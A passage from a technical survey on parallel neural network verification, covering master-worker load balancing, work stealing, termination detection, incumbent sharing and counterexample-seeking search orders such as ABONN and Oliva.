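is below a threshold. A collecting worker sends the subproblem with the lowest bound first and breaks ties in favour of fewer changed variable limits, because fewer changes usually leave a larger region to search. In a verifier, the corresponding choice would be the subproblem whose margin bound is furthest below zero, but the example from Fukuda and colleagues showed how weak a guide bounds can be to the work below a node.

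ParaSCIP also adjusts how many workers collect at once. It starts with one and adds another whenever the reserve has been empty for ten seconds. If the coordinator has to restart collecting within ten seconds, it doubles p. Using few collectors keeps the search focused on the hard part of the tree, and ParaSCIP adds more only when workers would otherwise be idle.

The largest run used 79,984 workers under a single coordinator on the Titan supercomputer. It was one of 48 runs, each continuing from a saved state of the previous one, that together solved one difficult problem in about 75 days, using 5,660 years of processor time. Workers were idle less than 2% of the time in many of these runs, but idle time peaked at 27.5% in one that stopped early because of a hardware error. Low idle time shows that the coordinator kept up with the workers, but some of their work may still have been unnecessary.

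*BiqBin* (2020) describes a solver for binary quadratic problems whose coordinator does even less. The coordinator records whether each worker is busy and reports which are free, and the busy workers send subproblems to the free ones.

*PEBBL* (Eckstein, Hart and Phillips, 2013) describes a library for parallel branch-and-bound with adjustable central control. Each cluster consists of a coordinator, called a hub, and its workers. A worker keeps a pool of subproblems and, whenever it creates or bounds one, decides at random whether to release it to the hub. With a release probability of 100%, the library behaves like an ordinary master-worker system. With a lower probability, the workers keep most subproblems and the hub uses the rest to correct imbalances. Workers adjust the probability according to their share of the total work.

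For each released subproblem, the hub receives only an 80-byte token containing the subproblem's identifier, location and bound. When the hub assigns the token to another worker, it notifies the worker holding the subproblem, which sends the data directly to the new owner. This keeps the hub's memory use and network traffic small even when subproblems are large.

Eckstein and colleagues tested PEBBL on the machine-learning problem of finding the combination of yes/no features that best separates two classes of data. They report almost linear speedup on more than 6,000 cores for sufficiently hard instances. In the journal version, Eckstein, Hart and Phillips (2015) also cite results for other systems, including ParaSCIP efficiencies of 76% on one integer program and 38% on another, both for 4,095 processors relative to 239. The problem matters as much as the design. These figures exclude any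 losses already present at 239 processors.

### When the master becomes the bottleneck

A master can handle only so many tasks per second. Suppose p workers each finish a task every g seconds, and the master needs h seconds to receive a result and send out the next task. Tasks reach the master at a rate of p/g, and it is busy for a fraction

ρ = p·h/g

of the time. When ρ reaches 1, at p = g/h workers, the master is saturated. It hands out 1/h tasks per second however many workers there are, so extra workers only wait longer.

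Workers wait for the master even before it saturates. If requests arrive at random and handling times are exponentially distributed with mean h, the mean wait before the master starts on a request is h·ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the fraction of time the master is busy. The wait is h when the master is busy half the time and 9h when it is busy 90% of the time. The formula overstates the wait near saturation because it assumes an unlimited supply of requests, while p workers can have at most p outstanding.

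The number of workers one master can serve can vary widely between verifiers. In the earlier comparison by Wang and colleagues, BaBSR averaged about 2.3 seconds per branch and β-CROWN about 0.44 milliseconds. If a master needed 0.1 milliseconds per task and each branch were a separate task, it could serve about 23,000 workers running BaBSR but only four running β-CROWN. β-CROWN is this fast because it bounds many subproblems in one GPU pass, so a sensible design would send it whole batches.

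In Eckstein and colleagues' experiments with PEBBL, subproblems took 0.01 to 0.02 seconds on the smaller data set and 0.7 to 0.8 seconds on the larger one. They judged both long enough for clusters of 128 processors. On the smaller data set, 128 workers complete 6,400 to 12,800 subproblems per second, so a hub that handled every subproblem would have about 0.08 to 0.16 milliseconds for each. If workers release only a fraction r of their subproblems, the hub's load falls to r·p·h/g, where p is the number of workers, h is the hub's time per subproblem, and g is a worker's time per subproblem.

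The simplest remedy is to make tasks larger. A worker can process a whole subtree before it contacts the master, as in ParaSCIP, or work for several seconds, as in Marabou. If Marabou's calls lasted five seconds on average, a thousand workers would send 200 requests per second, and the queue would keep up if it handled each in 5 milliseconds or less. A saturated queue therefore probably does not explain why the curve flattened in the cloud experiment, unless most calls were very short.

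But large tasks bring back the imbalance that sharing was meant to remove. If W is the total work in seconds and all tasks are independent and available from the start, handing each to the next free worker finishes within W/p + g, where g is now the length of the longest task. To keep the second term below a tenth of the first, g can be at most W/(10p). To keep the master from saturating, g must be at least p·h. Both conditions can hold only if

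p ≤ √(W/(10h)).

If a query needs ten hours on one core and the master takes 1 millisecond per task, the limit is about 1,900 workers. For a five-minute query, it is about 170. The limit is lower in a real tree because tasks vary in length and become available only as the search proceeds. The limit grows with the square root of the work, so using twice as many workers at the same efficiency requires a query with four times as much work.

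Status messages add to the coordinator's load even when workers rarely need new tasks. If each of ParaSCIP's 79,984 workers reported once a minute, the coordinator would receive about 1,300 messages per second and have 0.75 milliseconds to handle each. Shinano and colleagues found that these messages eventually became a bottleneck on large machines. They made the reports less frequent, which left the coordinator with slightly outdated information. To reduce messages further, a collecting worker sends many subproblems at once instead of waiting for a reply after each one.

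The load can also peak near the end of a run, when a few workers still hold large subtrees and most other subproblems take almost no time to solve. Each of these short tasks produces a completion message, and the messages can congest the network so much that the coordinator can't collect new work from the workers with large subtrees. ParaSCIP responds when fewer than 90% of workers have been active for ten seconds and there are more than 100 open subproblems per worker. The coordinator stops handing out work until it has collected a large enough supply, then distributes that to the idle workers.

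Another remedy is to use several masters. PEBBL starts additional clusters once one hub can't keep up, and the hubs then balance work among themselves. To total the workload, messages periodically travel through a tree of hubs, from the leaves to the root and back. PEBBL pairs hubs that have much more work than average with hubs that have much less, and each donor sends a block of tokens to its partner. In a tree where each hub has b children, a hub handles at most 4b + 10 messages per round, or 18 when b is 2, regardless of the number of hubs. Workers also release some subproblems directly to randomly chosen clusters, which spreads the work early in a run.

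ParaSCIP's first design had two layers of coordinators, but Shinano and colleagues saw no need for the second layer even with 80,000 cores. For still larger machines, they recommend giving each worker several cores and running a parallel solver inside it, so that the coordinator serves fewer, faster workers.

### Finding work for every core at the start

A tree search begins with one subproblem, so most workers are idle during ramp-up. At best, the frontier doubles with each round of splits, and it grows more slowly in a lopsided tree. If it doubles every round, reaching p subproblems takes log₂ p rounds, and the workers' idle time adds up to p·log₂ p − p + 1 task times. With 1,024 workers and 2.3 seconds per task, as for BaBSR, ramp-up takes 23 seconds and wastes almost six hours of worker time.

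Marabou shortens this phase by dividing the query into N₀ parts before trying to solve any of them. Every worker can start immediately, but the early splits rely only on information that is quick to compute, such as polarity, and some parts may be trivial to solve.

ParaSCIP offers two ramp-up methods. In normal ramp-up, workers that have a subproblem send every second child to the coordinator, which passes it to an idle worker. In racing ramp-up, each worker builds its own tree for the whole problem, using different settings. After a set time, the coordinator picks a winner by its lower bound and number of open subproblems, discards the other trees and distributes the winner's subproblems. *Faster exact solution of sparse MaxCut and QUBO problems* (2022) ends the race when one thread has created a set number of open subproblems.

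Racing still duplicates work, but it uses workers that would otherwise be idle and may find better early splits. Marabou's portfolio mode resembles a race that never distributes subproblems. A verifier could combine the two modes by stopping the portfolio after a while and dividing the best tree. Whether that would help is an open question. Even for mixed-integer programs, *N2N* (2025) considers better ramp-up methods worth investigating, especially when the root is slow to process or there are many workers.

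PEBBL can also parallelise the computation within each node during ramp-up. All processors build the same small tree in step, but they divide up the calculations for each node. In the machine-learning example, choosing a split means computing bounds for the children of every possible split, so each processor tests a share of the roughly 70 features. The processors then compare results and make the same choice. Once the tree has enough open subproblems, each processor keeps its own share and deletes the rest, which avoids sending subproblems between processors.

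Verifiers can similarly get early parallel work from their neurons. Marabou's iterative propagation, the preprocessing step that tries to rule out one state of each unstable neuron, can test all neurons separately. For an ACAS Xu network with 300 unstable neurons and a limit of two seconds per neuron, one pass takes at most about 75 seconds on eight cores and 20 seconds on 32. The limit also keeps the load balanced, since no worker can finish much more than two seconds after the others. Marabou repeats the pass until it fixes no more neurons, because each fixed neuron may make others easier to settle.

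*Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Zhao, Hijazi and colleagues, 2024) uses many more cores to tighten the bounds on each neuron's input. For each unstable neuron, it solves two mixed-integer programs, one for the largest possible input and one for the smallest. Each program includes only a few consecutive layers to keep it manageable. The programs for neurons in the same layer are independent, so they can run on separate threads or on separate machines that communicate through MPI, a standard message-passing interface. The layers have to go in order because each uses the bounds from the layers before it.

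The tests used digit classifiers with 256 neurons per layer and ran on 512 processor threads, two for each neuron in a layer. Each program had a limit of 30 seconds, so a layer took at most one minute however much the work varied between neurons. On average, the method left 102 neurons unstable, compared with 302 for CROWN. A mixed-integer solver then used these bounds to decide each query. With a total limit of 20 minutes per query, it solved 80 of 85 queries in an average of 155 seconds, including 90 seconds of tightening. With CROWN's bounds, it solved 62 in an average of 349 seconds.

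This comparison measures elapsed time rather than computing resources. Reserving 512 threads for 90 seconds uses almost 13 hours of thread time per query, while CROWN computed its bounds in under four seconds on one GPU. The extra computation is worthwhile on queries where it removes enough splits from the tree, but in the tests the bounds that needed less computation solved more queries when the time allowed was short. Each layer also has at most 512 separate programs, two per neuron, so additional machines would be mostly idle until the tree search begins.

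## Work stealing between cores and between machines

Every design in the previous section has a central component that holds subproblems or directs their movement, and that component can become overloaded. Work stealing doesn't need one, because idle workers take subproblems directly from other workers.

Blumofe and Leiserson (1999), in *Scheduling Multithreaded Computations by Work Stealing*, distinguish work stealing from work sharing by which processor starts a transfer. In work sharing, a processor that creates new tasks tries to pass some of them to other processors, whereas in work stealing, an idle processor tries to take tasks from others. When every processor is busy, work stealing moves no tasks, but work sharing still moves tasks that their creators could have processed themselves. By this definition, PEBBL's workers share work when they release a random fraction of their subproblems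 to a hub.

### One deque per worker

Each worker keeps its subproblems in a double-ended queue, or deque. The owner adds and removes subproblems at the bottom. Other workers, known as thieves, take them from the top.

```
one deque holds the original query; all others are empty
each worker repeats:
    if its own deque is not empty:
        S ← take the newest subproblem, from the bottom
        bound S and try an input, as in the sequential loop
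        if it finds a counterexample: stop everything, return "violated"
        if S is still open: split S and add both parts at the bottom
    otherwise:
        v ← another worker, picked at random
        if v's deque is not empty:
            move the oldest subproblem, at the top of v's deque, to its own
when all deques are empty, no worker is busy
and no subproblem is in transit: return "verified"
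```

Because the owner always takes the newest subproblem, it searches depth-first. After each split it continues with one part and leaves the other in the deque, so the deque holds about one waiting subproblem for each level of the current path. The oldest one, at the top, has been through the fewest splits, so it usually has the largest subtree and keeps the thief busy longest. Using opposite ends also reduces contention. As Third Bit's *A Work-Stealing Scheduler* explains, an owner and a thief compete for the same task only when the deque is almost empty.

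Depth-first order can help a verifier even on a single core. Bak and colleagues compared it with breadth-first order in an early version of their path enumeration, using 180 ACAS Xu queries and a ten-minute limit. Depth-first search solved about 120 queries and breadth-first about 90. Most of the difference came from violated properties, because depth-first search often found a counterexample quickly. For properties that held, the two orders took similar times, but depth-first search needed much less memory to store waiting work.

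### Six steal attempts on the eight subtrees

A few steals can quickly correct the bad partition in the earlier example of eight subtrees. Workers 1 to 8 are numbered from the largest subtree (700 nodes) to the smallest (5 nodes). We assume that every split divides the remaining nodes evenly and that a steal takes no time.

In its first five steps, worker 1 processes five nodes. Its deque then holds six subproblems, with 350, 174, 87, 43, 21 and 20 nodes from top to bottom. Worker 8 has just finished its own subtree. If it picks worker 1 as its victim, it takes the subproblem with 350 nodes, about half of worker 1's remaining work. The table continues from there with one possible sequence of random choices.

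| After step | Thief | Victim | Victim's remaining nodes | Nodes stolen | Nodes left with victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 1 | 695 | 350 | 345 |
| 10 | 7 | 8 | 345 | 175 | 170 |
| 15 | 6 | 1 | 335 | 174 | 161 |
| 30 | 5 | 4 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 30 | 5 | 2 | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| 40 | 4 | 6 | 149 | 87 | 62 |

Worker 7 steals from worker 8, which had stolen work five steps earlier, so the large subtree spreads through the group without every thief having to find worker 1. Worker 5's first attempt fails because worker 4 has already taken the last subproblem from its own deque and started on it, so worker 5 tries another victim.

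No worker is idle in the first 40 steps. Under the static partition, five of the eight would have run out of work by then. After the last steal in the table, worker 7 has the largest remaining load, with 145 nodes. Even if stealing stopped there, the search would end at step 185 instead of step 700, and further steals would bring it closer to the ideal 125.

The example depends on even splits. In a subtree that is nearly a chain, most waiting subproblems are single leaves. A thief finishes a leaf in one step and then has to steal again, so there are more transfers and each one moves less work.

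### What the theorems guarantee

Blumofe and Leiserson prove that random stealing stays efficient whatever the shape of the tree. Let T₁ be the total work, P the number of processors and T∞ the time along the longest chain of dependent tasks, which is the time that unlimited processors would need. The expected running time is

T₁/P + O(T∞),

where O(T∞) means at most some constant multiple of T∞. T₁/P and T∞ are the earlier lower limits W/p and D in different notation, so this is within a constant factor of the best possible time.

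In the proof, every processor pays one dollar per step into one of three buckets. A processor pays into the work bucket when it executes a task, the steal bucket when it starts a steal attempt, and the wait bucket when its steal request is waiting at a victim. The work bucket ends with exactly T₁ dollars. The steal bucket's expected total is at most a constant times P·T∞, and the wait bucket's is no larger than the number of steal attempts. Adding the three totals and dividing by P gives the bound.

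The difficult step in the proof is bounding the number of steal attempts. Blumofe and Leiserson show that a task holding up the rest of the computation has at most one other task above it in its processor's deque. They group the steal attempts into rounds of at least 3P. The probability that a whole round misses a particular processor is at most (1 − 1/P)³ᴾ, which is less than 5%. After a few rounds, thieves have almost certainly reached the task that was holding up the rest, and the computation moves one step further along its longest chain. This argument relies on thieves taking from the top of the deque.

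The expected number of steal attempts therefore depends on the depth of the tree and the number of processors, but not on the total work. If a verification query produces ten times as many subproblems at the same depth, the limit on steals stays the same, while a central queue would have to handle ten times as many tasks.

The theorem doesn't specify the constant, but Blumofe and Leiserson report that T₁/P + T∞ accurately predicts running times for programs in Cilk, a C-based language that uses their scheduler. For the eight subtrees, the formula gives 125 + 30 = 155 steps, the same as the upper limit calculated earlier for workers that share subproblems instantly.

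They also bound memory and communication. P processors need at most P times the memory of one. In the example, where no path is longer than 30 nodes, each worker stores about 30 waiting subproblems at most, and all eight store about 240. A breadth-first search may have to store half the tree. The expected communication, in bytes, is at most a constant times

P · T∞ · (1 + n) · S,

where S is the size of the largest task's data and n is the largest number of times that a task reports to its parent.

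### Where branch-and-bound fits the assumptions

The theorems assume that the set of tasks doesn't depend on which worker processes them or when. A verifier satisfies this condition if the property holds and the rule for choosing splits uses only information from the subproblem. The tree is then the same whatever order the subproblems are processed in. If the property is violated, the search stops at the first counterexample, so the amount of work depends on that order. The condition also fails if workers use each other's results to close subproblems or choose splits.

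Blumofe and Leiserson also require a computation to be "fully strict", meaning that a task sends results only to its parent. Plain branch-and-bound meets this requirement because a closed subproblem only has to report that it is closed. Exchanging information between distant branches would violate it. Blumofe and Leiserson mention a later result, from 1998, that keeps the time bound up to a constant factor for any pattern of dependencies but does not extend the memory and communication bounds.

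Bounding calls of unequal length cause no difficulty, because T₁ and T∞ can be measured in seconds. A more restrictive assumption is that a victim answers a steal request within a constant time. This is realistic for threads that share memory but may not be for machines on a network.

Karp and Zhang (1993), in *Randomized parallel algorithms for backtrack search and branch-and-bound computation*, had already analysed tree search specifically. In backtrack search, the processors must explore a whole tree, and idle ones steal work from others chosen at random. In branch-and-bound, the best order depends on the bounds, so each processor sends every new subproblem to a random processor and always works on the most promising one it holds. This is work sharing by Blumofe and Leiserson's definition. Karp and Zhang show that its running time is likely to be within a constant factor of a lower limit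 for any method. According to Stanford's *Parallel Search Algorithms*, distributing work randomly removes the need for complex global data structures.

Despite its name, a branch-and-bound verifier is closer to the backtrack case. Its incumbent is fixed at zero, so when the property holds, the verifier must process every subproblem in the tree, in any order. Sending each new subproblem to another processor would add communication without reducing the work. *Space-efficient parallel algorithms for combinatorial search problems* (Pietracaprina, Pucci and colleagues, 2015) gives a randomised backtrack method for machines with separate memories. On p processors, it searches a tree with n nodes and height h in O(n/p + h) time with high probability, which is the best possible bound. A deterministic version takes O(n/p + h log p) time.

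### nnenum's threads

The clearest example of load balancing between a verifier's threads is nnenum, a path-enumeration tool by Bak and colleagues. Each thread keeps a local set of unfinished paths and runs the sequential algorithm on it. From time to time, the threads record the sizes of their local sets in a shared data structure. If a thread has run out of paths, the others push some of theirs to a global queue, where the idle thread can collect them.

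Bak and colleagues call this work stealing, but it is closer to work sharing because the busy threads start the transfer. It still has the main advantage of stealing, which is that no work moves while every thread is busy. An idle thread has to wait until a busy one next checks the recorded sizes, but no thread ever needs access to another thread's local set. This is convenient in Python, in which Bak's *nnenum* is written, because parallel Python workers are often separate processes with separate memories.

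On a laptop, twelve threads solved all 180 queries from ACAS Xu properties 1 to 4, each within ten minutes. A single thread running the same optimised algorithm solved 166. The other 14 all concern property 1, which holds for every network, so the parallel version had to enumerate every path to prove it.

For the 31 networks on which one thread finished property 1, the published times total 8,333 seconds with one thread and 1,757 seconds with twelve, a speedup of 4.7. The speedups for individual networks range from 4.4 to 5.1. The laptop has six physical cores that each run two threads, so the efficiency is 79% per core, or 40% per thread.

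Results for violated properties are far less regular because they depend on luck in the search order. On property 2, using twelve threads in nnenum cut the time for one network from 61 seconds to 1 and for another from 26 seconds to 21, but raised it for a third from 2 seconds to 5.

Bak and colleagues measured scaling on one hard query with 484,555 paths, varying the number of cores on the laptop and on a rented server with 48 physical cores. Doubling the cores roughly halved the running time on both machines, up to the number of physical cores. Running two threads per core gave comparatively little further speedup. The server finished in about 15 seconds with all its cores, and about 90% of the computation time still went into propagating sets rather than managing shared data. A single thread on the laptop took 655 seconds, but comparing that with the server's time doesn't give a valid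 speedup because the machines have different processors.

Path enumeration is an easy case for load balancing. The scaling query has hundreds of thousands of paths, and each took a single laptop thread only 1.4 milliseconds on average, so there was nearly always work to hand over. A branch-and-bound verifier may produce a much smaller tree. Rubies-Royo and colleagues needed 369 leaves for property 9, which is fewer than eight per core on 48 cores, and much of the run would be spent ramping up.

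Reducing the search tree can also save more time than dividing it among workers. Later versions of nnenum combine path enumeration with approximate bounds that can close a whole region at once. According to Bak, the tool solved every ACAS Xu benchmark in the 2020 verification competition in under 10 seconds. By comparison, the slowest of the 180 earlier queries on properties 1 to 4 took 408 seconds on twelve threads. Differences in hardware and queries may explain part of the gap.

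nnenum still runs on ordinary processors, and faster competitors have overtaken it. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, ranked it 11th of 13 tools. It ran on a machine with 64 virtual CPUs, while the eight highest-ranked tools all used a machine of equal cost with a GPU. The ranking reflects bounding methods and the range of networks each tool supports, so it isn't a test of nnenum's load balancing.

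### The latency of a steal

A steal between threads is a short operation on shared memory, whereas a thief stealing from another machine must send a request over the network and wait for the victim to reply. If the victim has no work to give, the wait is wasted and the thief must ask another machine.

Gast, Khatiri and colleagues (2018), in *A new analysis of Work Stealing with latency*, add this delay to the standard model for a large collection of independent tasks. They aim to predict how many processors are worth using for a given amount of work on a given platform. Without any delay, the expected number of steals is proportional to p·log₂W, where p is the number of processors and W is the total work. *Work Stealing with latency* (2018) reports simulations in which the number of steals changes with the delay, but not in proportion to it, so multiplying the no-delay number by the delay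 is not enough to account for the network.

*Work Stealing Simulator* (2019) gives a formula fitted to many simulated runs. With latency λ, the expected makespan is about

W/p + 3.8·λ·log₂(W/λ).

The proven upper bound has a similar form but a constant of about 16, which the paper attributes mainly to approximations in the proof. The fitted formula can be used to estimate how many workers can share a query before efficiency falls below 90%. The table gives these estimates for a query that takes one worker an hour.

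| Latency of a steal | Time added to W/p | Workers at 90% efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 0.08 seconds | about 4,800 |
| 10 milliseconds | 0.7 seconds | about 570 |
| 100 milliseconds | 5.8 seconds | about 70 |
| 1 second | 45 seconds | about 9 |

These estimates are optimistic for branch-and-bound because they assume that all tasks are independent and available from the start, whereas a tree search also needs time to follow its longest path. Using the proven constant instead of the fitted one would reduce the numbers of workers to about a quarter. The trend is still useful. Doubling the work nearly doubles the number of workers that stealing can use at the same efficiency, while the limit for a central queue grows only with the square root of the work.

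Latency depends on how often the victim checks for requests as well as on the speed of the network. If a verifier checks for messages only between bounding calls, a thief may wait for a whole call to finish. BaBSR averaged about 2.3 seconds per branch, so a request that arrives at a random moment would wait more than a second on average. That corresponds to the last row of the table, where the limit is only nine workers. A separate thread that answers requests while the main one computes bounds would avoid most of this wait.

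### Choosing a victim and an amount

Picking victims at random works well while most workers have something to steal, but badly at the start and end of a search, when few do. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 workers have subproblems to spare. A thief then needs about 100 attempts on average to find one, which takes a tenth of a second at one millisecond per attempt. The 990 thieves together send 990,000 requests per second, or nearly 1,000 per second to each worker. If answering a request takes 0.1 milliseconds, the few workers with subproblems spend about a tenth of their time answering requests.

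One remedy is to limit how many workers try to steal at once. According to totoro-jam's *work stealing*, a comparison of implementations, the Rust library Tokio lets a worker start stealing only if fewer than half of the workers are already searching for work.

A more thorough remedy is for idle workers to stop sending steal requests. Saraswat, Kambadur and colleagues (2011), in *Lifeline-based Global Load Balancing*, arrange the workers in a fixed network of links called lifelines. A worker that has failed to steal several times in a row notifies its lifeline neighbours and then waits. When one of those neighbours has work to spare, it sends some along the lifeline, and the reactivated worker shares that work with any idle workers waiting on it.

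A lifeline network can be a hypercube, in which each worker has a binary number and two workers are linked if their numbers differ in exactly one digit. With 1,024 workers, each has ten lifelines, and work can reach any worker from any other in at most ten transfers. A newly idle worker tries to steal work. Once it has stopped trying, a busy neighbour can send it work, much as nnenum's threads do.

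Thieves also need a rule for how much to take. The algorithm of Blumofe and Leiserson moves one task at a time, while Go's scheduler takes half of the victim's queue, according to the totoro-jam page. The better choice for a search tree depends on the tree's shape. After five steps in the earlier example, worker 1's six subproblems had 350, 174, 87, 43, 21 and 20 nodes. Taking only the oldest subproblem divides the work almost exactly in half, while taking the oldest three moves 611 of the 695 nodes. But if the deque holds six single leaves, taking one gives the thief only one bounding call to run, which may be shorter than the steal. Taking three spreads the steal's latency over three calls.

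Dask is a Python system for distributing general computations. According to Dask's *Work Stealing*, it favours stealing tasks that take long to compute relative to the time needed to move their data. A central scheduler, rather than the idle or the busy worker, decides which task to move. Before moving a task, the scheduler requests it from the busy worker, which releases it only if it hasn't started running it. This prevents two workers from running the same task.

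Running a subproblem twice wastes time but can't change the verifier's answer. If a subproblem is lost because a message disappears or a machine crashes, part of the input region remains unchecked, and the verifier may report a false property as verified. A sender should therefore keep a copy of each stolen subproblem until it receives confirmation that another worker has closed it or stored it safely.

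### Knowing when the search has finished

A counterexample ends the search immediately, and the worker that finds it only has to notify the others. Reporting "verified" is harder because it requires confirming that no open subproblem remains anywhere.

Threads that share memory can track unfinished subproblems with a single counter. It starts at 1, rises by 1 with every split and falls by 1 whenever a worker closes a subproblem. When it reaches zero, the proof is complete. If bounding calls are very short, constant updates to the counter can slow all the threads down, so each thread may combine several changes into one update. It must then apply any increase before another thread can steal the new subproblems, or the counter could reach zero too early.

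When workers run on separate machines, a coordinator that polls them one at a time can wrongly conclude that they are all idle. Suppose worker A is idle and has sent a steal request to worker B. A reports to the coordinator that it is idle. B then sends A a subproblem, finishes its own work and also reports that it is idle. Both reports were true when sent, but A now has an open subproblem.

Token passing avoids this mistake. The workers form a ring and pass a small message, the token, around it. Each worker holds the token until the worker is idle, then adds to the token's total the number of subproblems it has sent minus the number it has received since the search began. If it has received any subproblem since it last passed the token, it also marks the token. The search is over if the token returns unmarked to the worker that started it, the total is zero, and that worker is idle and has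 received no subproblems since it sent the token out.

In the example, suppose A starts the token before B sends the subproblem. If the subproblem is still in transit when the token returns, the total is 1. If it has arrived, the total is 0, but A has recorded that it received something. Either way, A starts another round. The total detects subproblems that are still on the network, and the marks detect workers that became active again after the token passed them.

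Message counting can do the same without a ring. A coordinator collects the number of subproblems each idle worker has sent and received, computes a total for each, and then repeats the process. If all four totals are equal, nothing was in transit and no worker had become active in between. Neither method needs to count steal requests, because a request by itself never creates work.

These checks take little time compared with a long search. With 1,000 workers and one millisecond per message, a token takes a second to go round the ring, and it usually has to go round more than once. If the workers are arranged in a tree instead, and each combines the counts from two others, a round takes about 20 milliseconds, including the time to send the request down the tree.

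Lifelines simplify termination detection because quiet workers send no steal requests. The computation ends exactly when every worker has gone quiet. Saraswat and colleagues wrote their system in X10, a parallel programming language that can detect this condition automatically, so the application needs no termination code.

For a verifier, an error in termination detection is worse than a slow search. In the verification competition, Ladner and colleagues give 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for an incorrect one, so a single premature "verified" cancels out fifteen solved queries.

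### Evidence from other tree searches

No published neural network verifier appears to steal subproblems across machines. The nearest examples are gg-Marabou, which sends tasks to cloud workers through a shared platform, and work by Zhao and colleagues, which uses several machines to tighten the bounds on individual neurons before any tree search begins. The competition gives developers little reason to add stealing between machines, since it runs every tool on a single machine.

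The evidence for stealing at this scale therefore comes from other problems. Blumofe and Leiserson's Cilk ran on several machines whose processors had separate memories. Socrates, a chess program that used Cilk, came second in the 1995 computer chess world championship, running on a machine with 1,824 nodes. Chess programs search irregular trees and skip branches that can't affect the result, so they resemble branch-and-bound more closely than most parallel programs do. The result shows that the system worked at that size, but not how efficiently it ran.

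In Unbalanced Tree Search, a common benchmark for distributed stealing, the program counts the nodes of an artificial tree. A hash function determines how many children each node has, so the program can't know the size of a subtree without exploring it, and a static partition works badly. Saraswat and colleagues tested lifelines on this benchmark and claim efficiency at least as good as earlier published results, in some cases over a wider range of machine sizes.

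The benchmark is in some ways harder than verification because processing a node requires little more than computing a hash, so any overhead from stealing takes up a large share of the total time. The same overhead would be negligible next to a linear program that runs for two seconds. The benchmark is easier in other ways because its nodes take very little memory and all need about the same time, and no worker can use information found by another. Its trees are also large enough to occupy thousands of workers, whereas most of the image-classifier trees that Zhang, Fukuda and colleagues counted had fewer than 1,000 nodes when the search ended or ran out of time.

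A GPU verifier would need larger steals than these systems usually make, because a thief would have to take enough subproblems to fill a batch. Depth-first search keeps only about one waiting subproblem per level, so to supply a batch, a victim would need a much larger frontier than the memory bound of Blumofe and Leiserson assumes.

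## What workers tell each other, and what it costs

The workers described so far exchange subproblems and short messages about who is busy. Parallel optimisation solvers also exchange results, above all the incumbent, which is the best solution found so far. Suppose several workers search for the smallest margin over an input region, and one of them finds an input with a margin of 0.4. Another worker's best margin is 0.9, and its subproblems have lower bounds of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. It would have to process all four without the first worker's result, but once it receives that result it can drop the two with bounds of 0.5 and 0.7.

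In a yes-or-no query, workers don't need to share a threshold, because they all start with a threshold of zero. If the property holds and the splitting rule uses only information from the subproblem, the workers need no results from each other. If the property is false, they need one message, telling them to stop. The tree of 1,000 workers described for termination detection can deliver it in under 20 milliseconds.

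### Queries that need an incumbent

Some users want the smallest margin itself, for instance to see how close a property came to failing. Finding it requires an incumbent and usually a larger tree. If the true minimum is 1, a yes-or-no query closes a subproblem once its bound is above 0, while an exact search must keep splitting until the bound reaches 1.

A worker that receives a new incumbent late processes some subproblems it could have discarded. At β-CROWN's average of 0.44 milliseconds per branch, a worker processes two or three subproblems during a one-millisecond delay. At BaBSR's 2.3 seconds per branch, the same delay hardly matters. Each message is a single number, so workers can send every improvement with little overhead.

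Wang and colleagues also stop their search early and report the lower bound proved so far. While a yes-or-no query is still open, that bound is the lowest one on the frontier. With several workers, each can send its lowest bound to a coordinator, which takes the minimum. The coordinator must also include subproblems in transit between workers, as in termination detection, or the reported bound may be too high.

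Incumbents also matter in the search for the largest certified radius, which is the largest perturbation of an image that provably cannot change its label. One approach is bisection, which runs one yes-or-no query at each step. Zhang and colleagues chose their perturbation sizes with a similar search between 0 and 16/255 of the pixel range. Narrowing that range by a factor of 256 through bisection takes eight queries in sequence. Fifteen workers that each test a different radius divide the range into 16 parts per round, so they need two rounds. If all queries took equally long, the speedup would be 4 and the efficiency 27%.

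Workers can avoid some queries by sharing results before a round ends. A proof at one radius covers every smaller radius, and a counterexample at some distance from the image disproves robustness at every radius at least that large. Alternatively, one tree search can minimise the distance to a counterexample directly. The incumbent is then the closest counterexample found so far, and workers discard any subproblem whose inputs all lie at least that far from the image.

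### The order of the search

Depth-first search needs less memory than breadth-first search whether or not the property holds. The search order affects running time mainly when the property is violated, because it determines how soon a worker reaches a counterexample.

The individual running times behind the earlier comparison by Bak and colleagues closely fit this division. Depth-first search solved 124 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries, and breadth-first search solved 90. Both solved all 90 queries from properties 3 and 4. The other 34 that depth-first search solved were all violated cases of property 2, and breadth-first search finished none of them within ten minutes. Depth-first search found a counterexample for one of them in 0.7 seconds. Where a property held, the two took similar times, such as 526 seconds for depth-first and 561 for breadth-first on property 3 and the first network.

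Best-first search takes the most promising subproblem on the whole frontier, such as the one with the lowest bound. In an exact search for the smallest margin, this avoids splitting subproblems that a better incumbent would have discarded. However, it needs one global ranking. A worker with its own queue takes the best subproblem it holds, which may rank far down globally.

Suppose a random rule has spread a large frontier across eight workers. The probability that the eight most promising subproblems all sit on different workers is 8!/8⁸, or 0.24%. On average, about 5.3 workers hold at least one of the eight, so the first round processes about five of these subproblems. With work stealing, each worker's subproblems come from a few subtrees, so the best ones may be more concentrated. A central priority queue restores the best-first order but brings back the load on the master.

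### ABONN and Oliva

Two related verifiers, ABONN by Fukuda and colleagues and Oliva by Zhang and colleagues, replace the breadth-first order with one that looks for counterexamples. Both give each open subproblem the score

λ · depth/K + (1 − λ) · L/L_min,

where L is its lower bound, L_min is the lowest bound found, K is the number of ReLUs in the network and λ is a weight, normally 0.5. A deep subproblem scores higher because its relaxation is tighter, so a bound that is still negative is less likely to be a false alarm. A bound far below zero also raises the score. Each parent takes the higher of its children's scores, and this continues up to the root. The verifier can therefore find a promising leaf by starting at the root and choosing one child at each level.

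The greedy version of Oliva always follows the higher score. A second version borrows from simulated annealing, an optimisation method that makes many random choices early on and fewer later. It sometimes picks a child at random, with a probability that falls as the search continues. ABONN uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method familiar from game-playing programs, and adds a bonus for children it has explored less:

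c · √(2 ln N / n),

where N is the number of nodes in the parent's subtree, n is the number in the child's and c is 0.2. If a parent's subtree has 100 nodes, with 80 below one child and 19 below the other, the bonuses are 0.07 and 0.14. The search then chooses the smaller side unless its score is more than about 0.07 lower.

The table gives the number of queries solved within 1,000 seconds, with Oliva in its greedy version.

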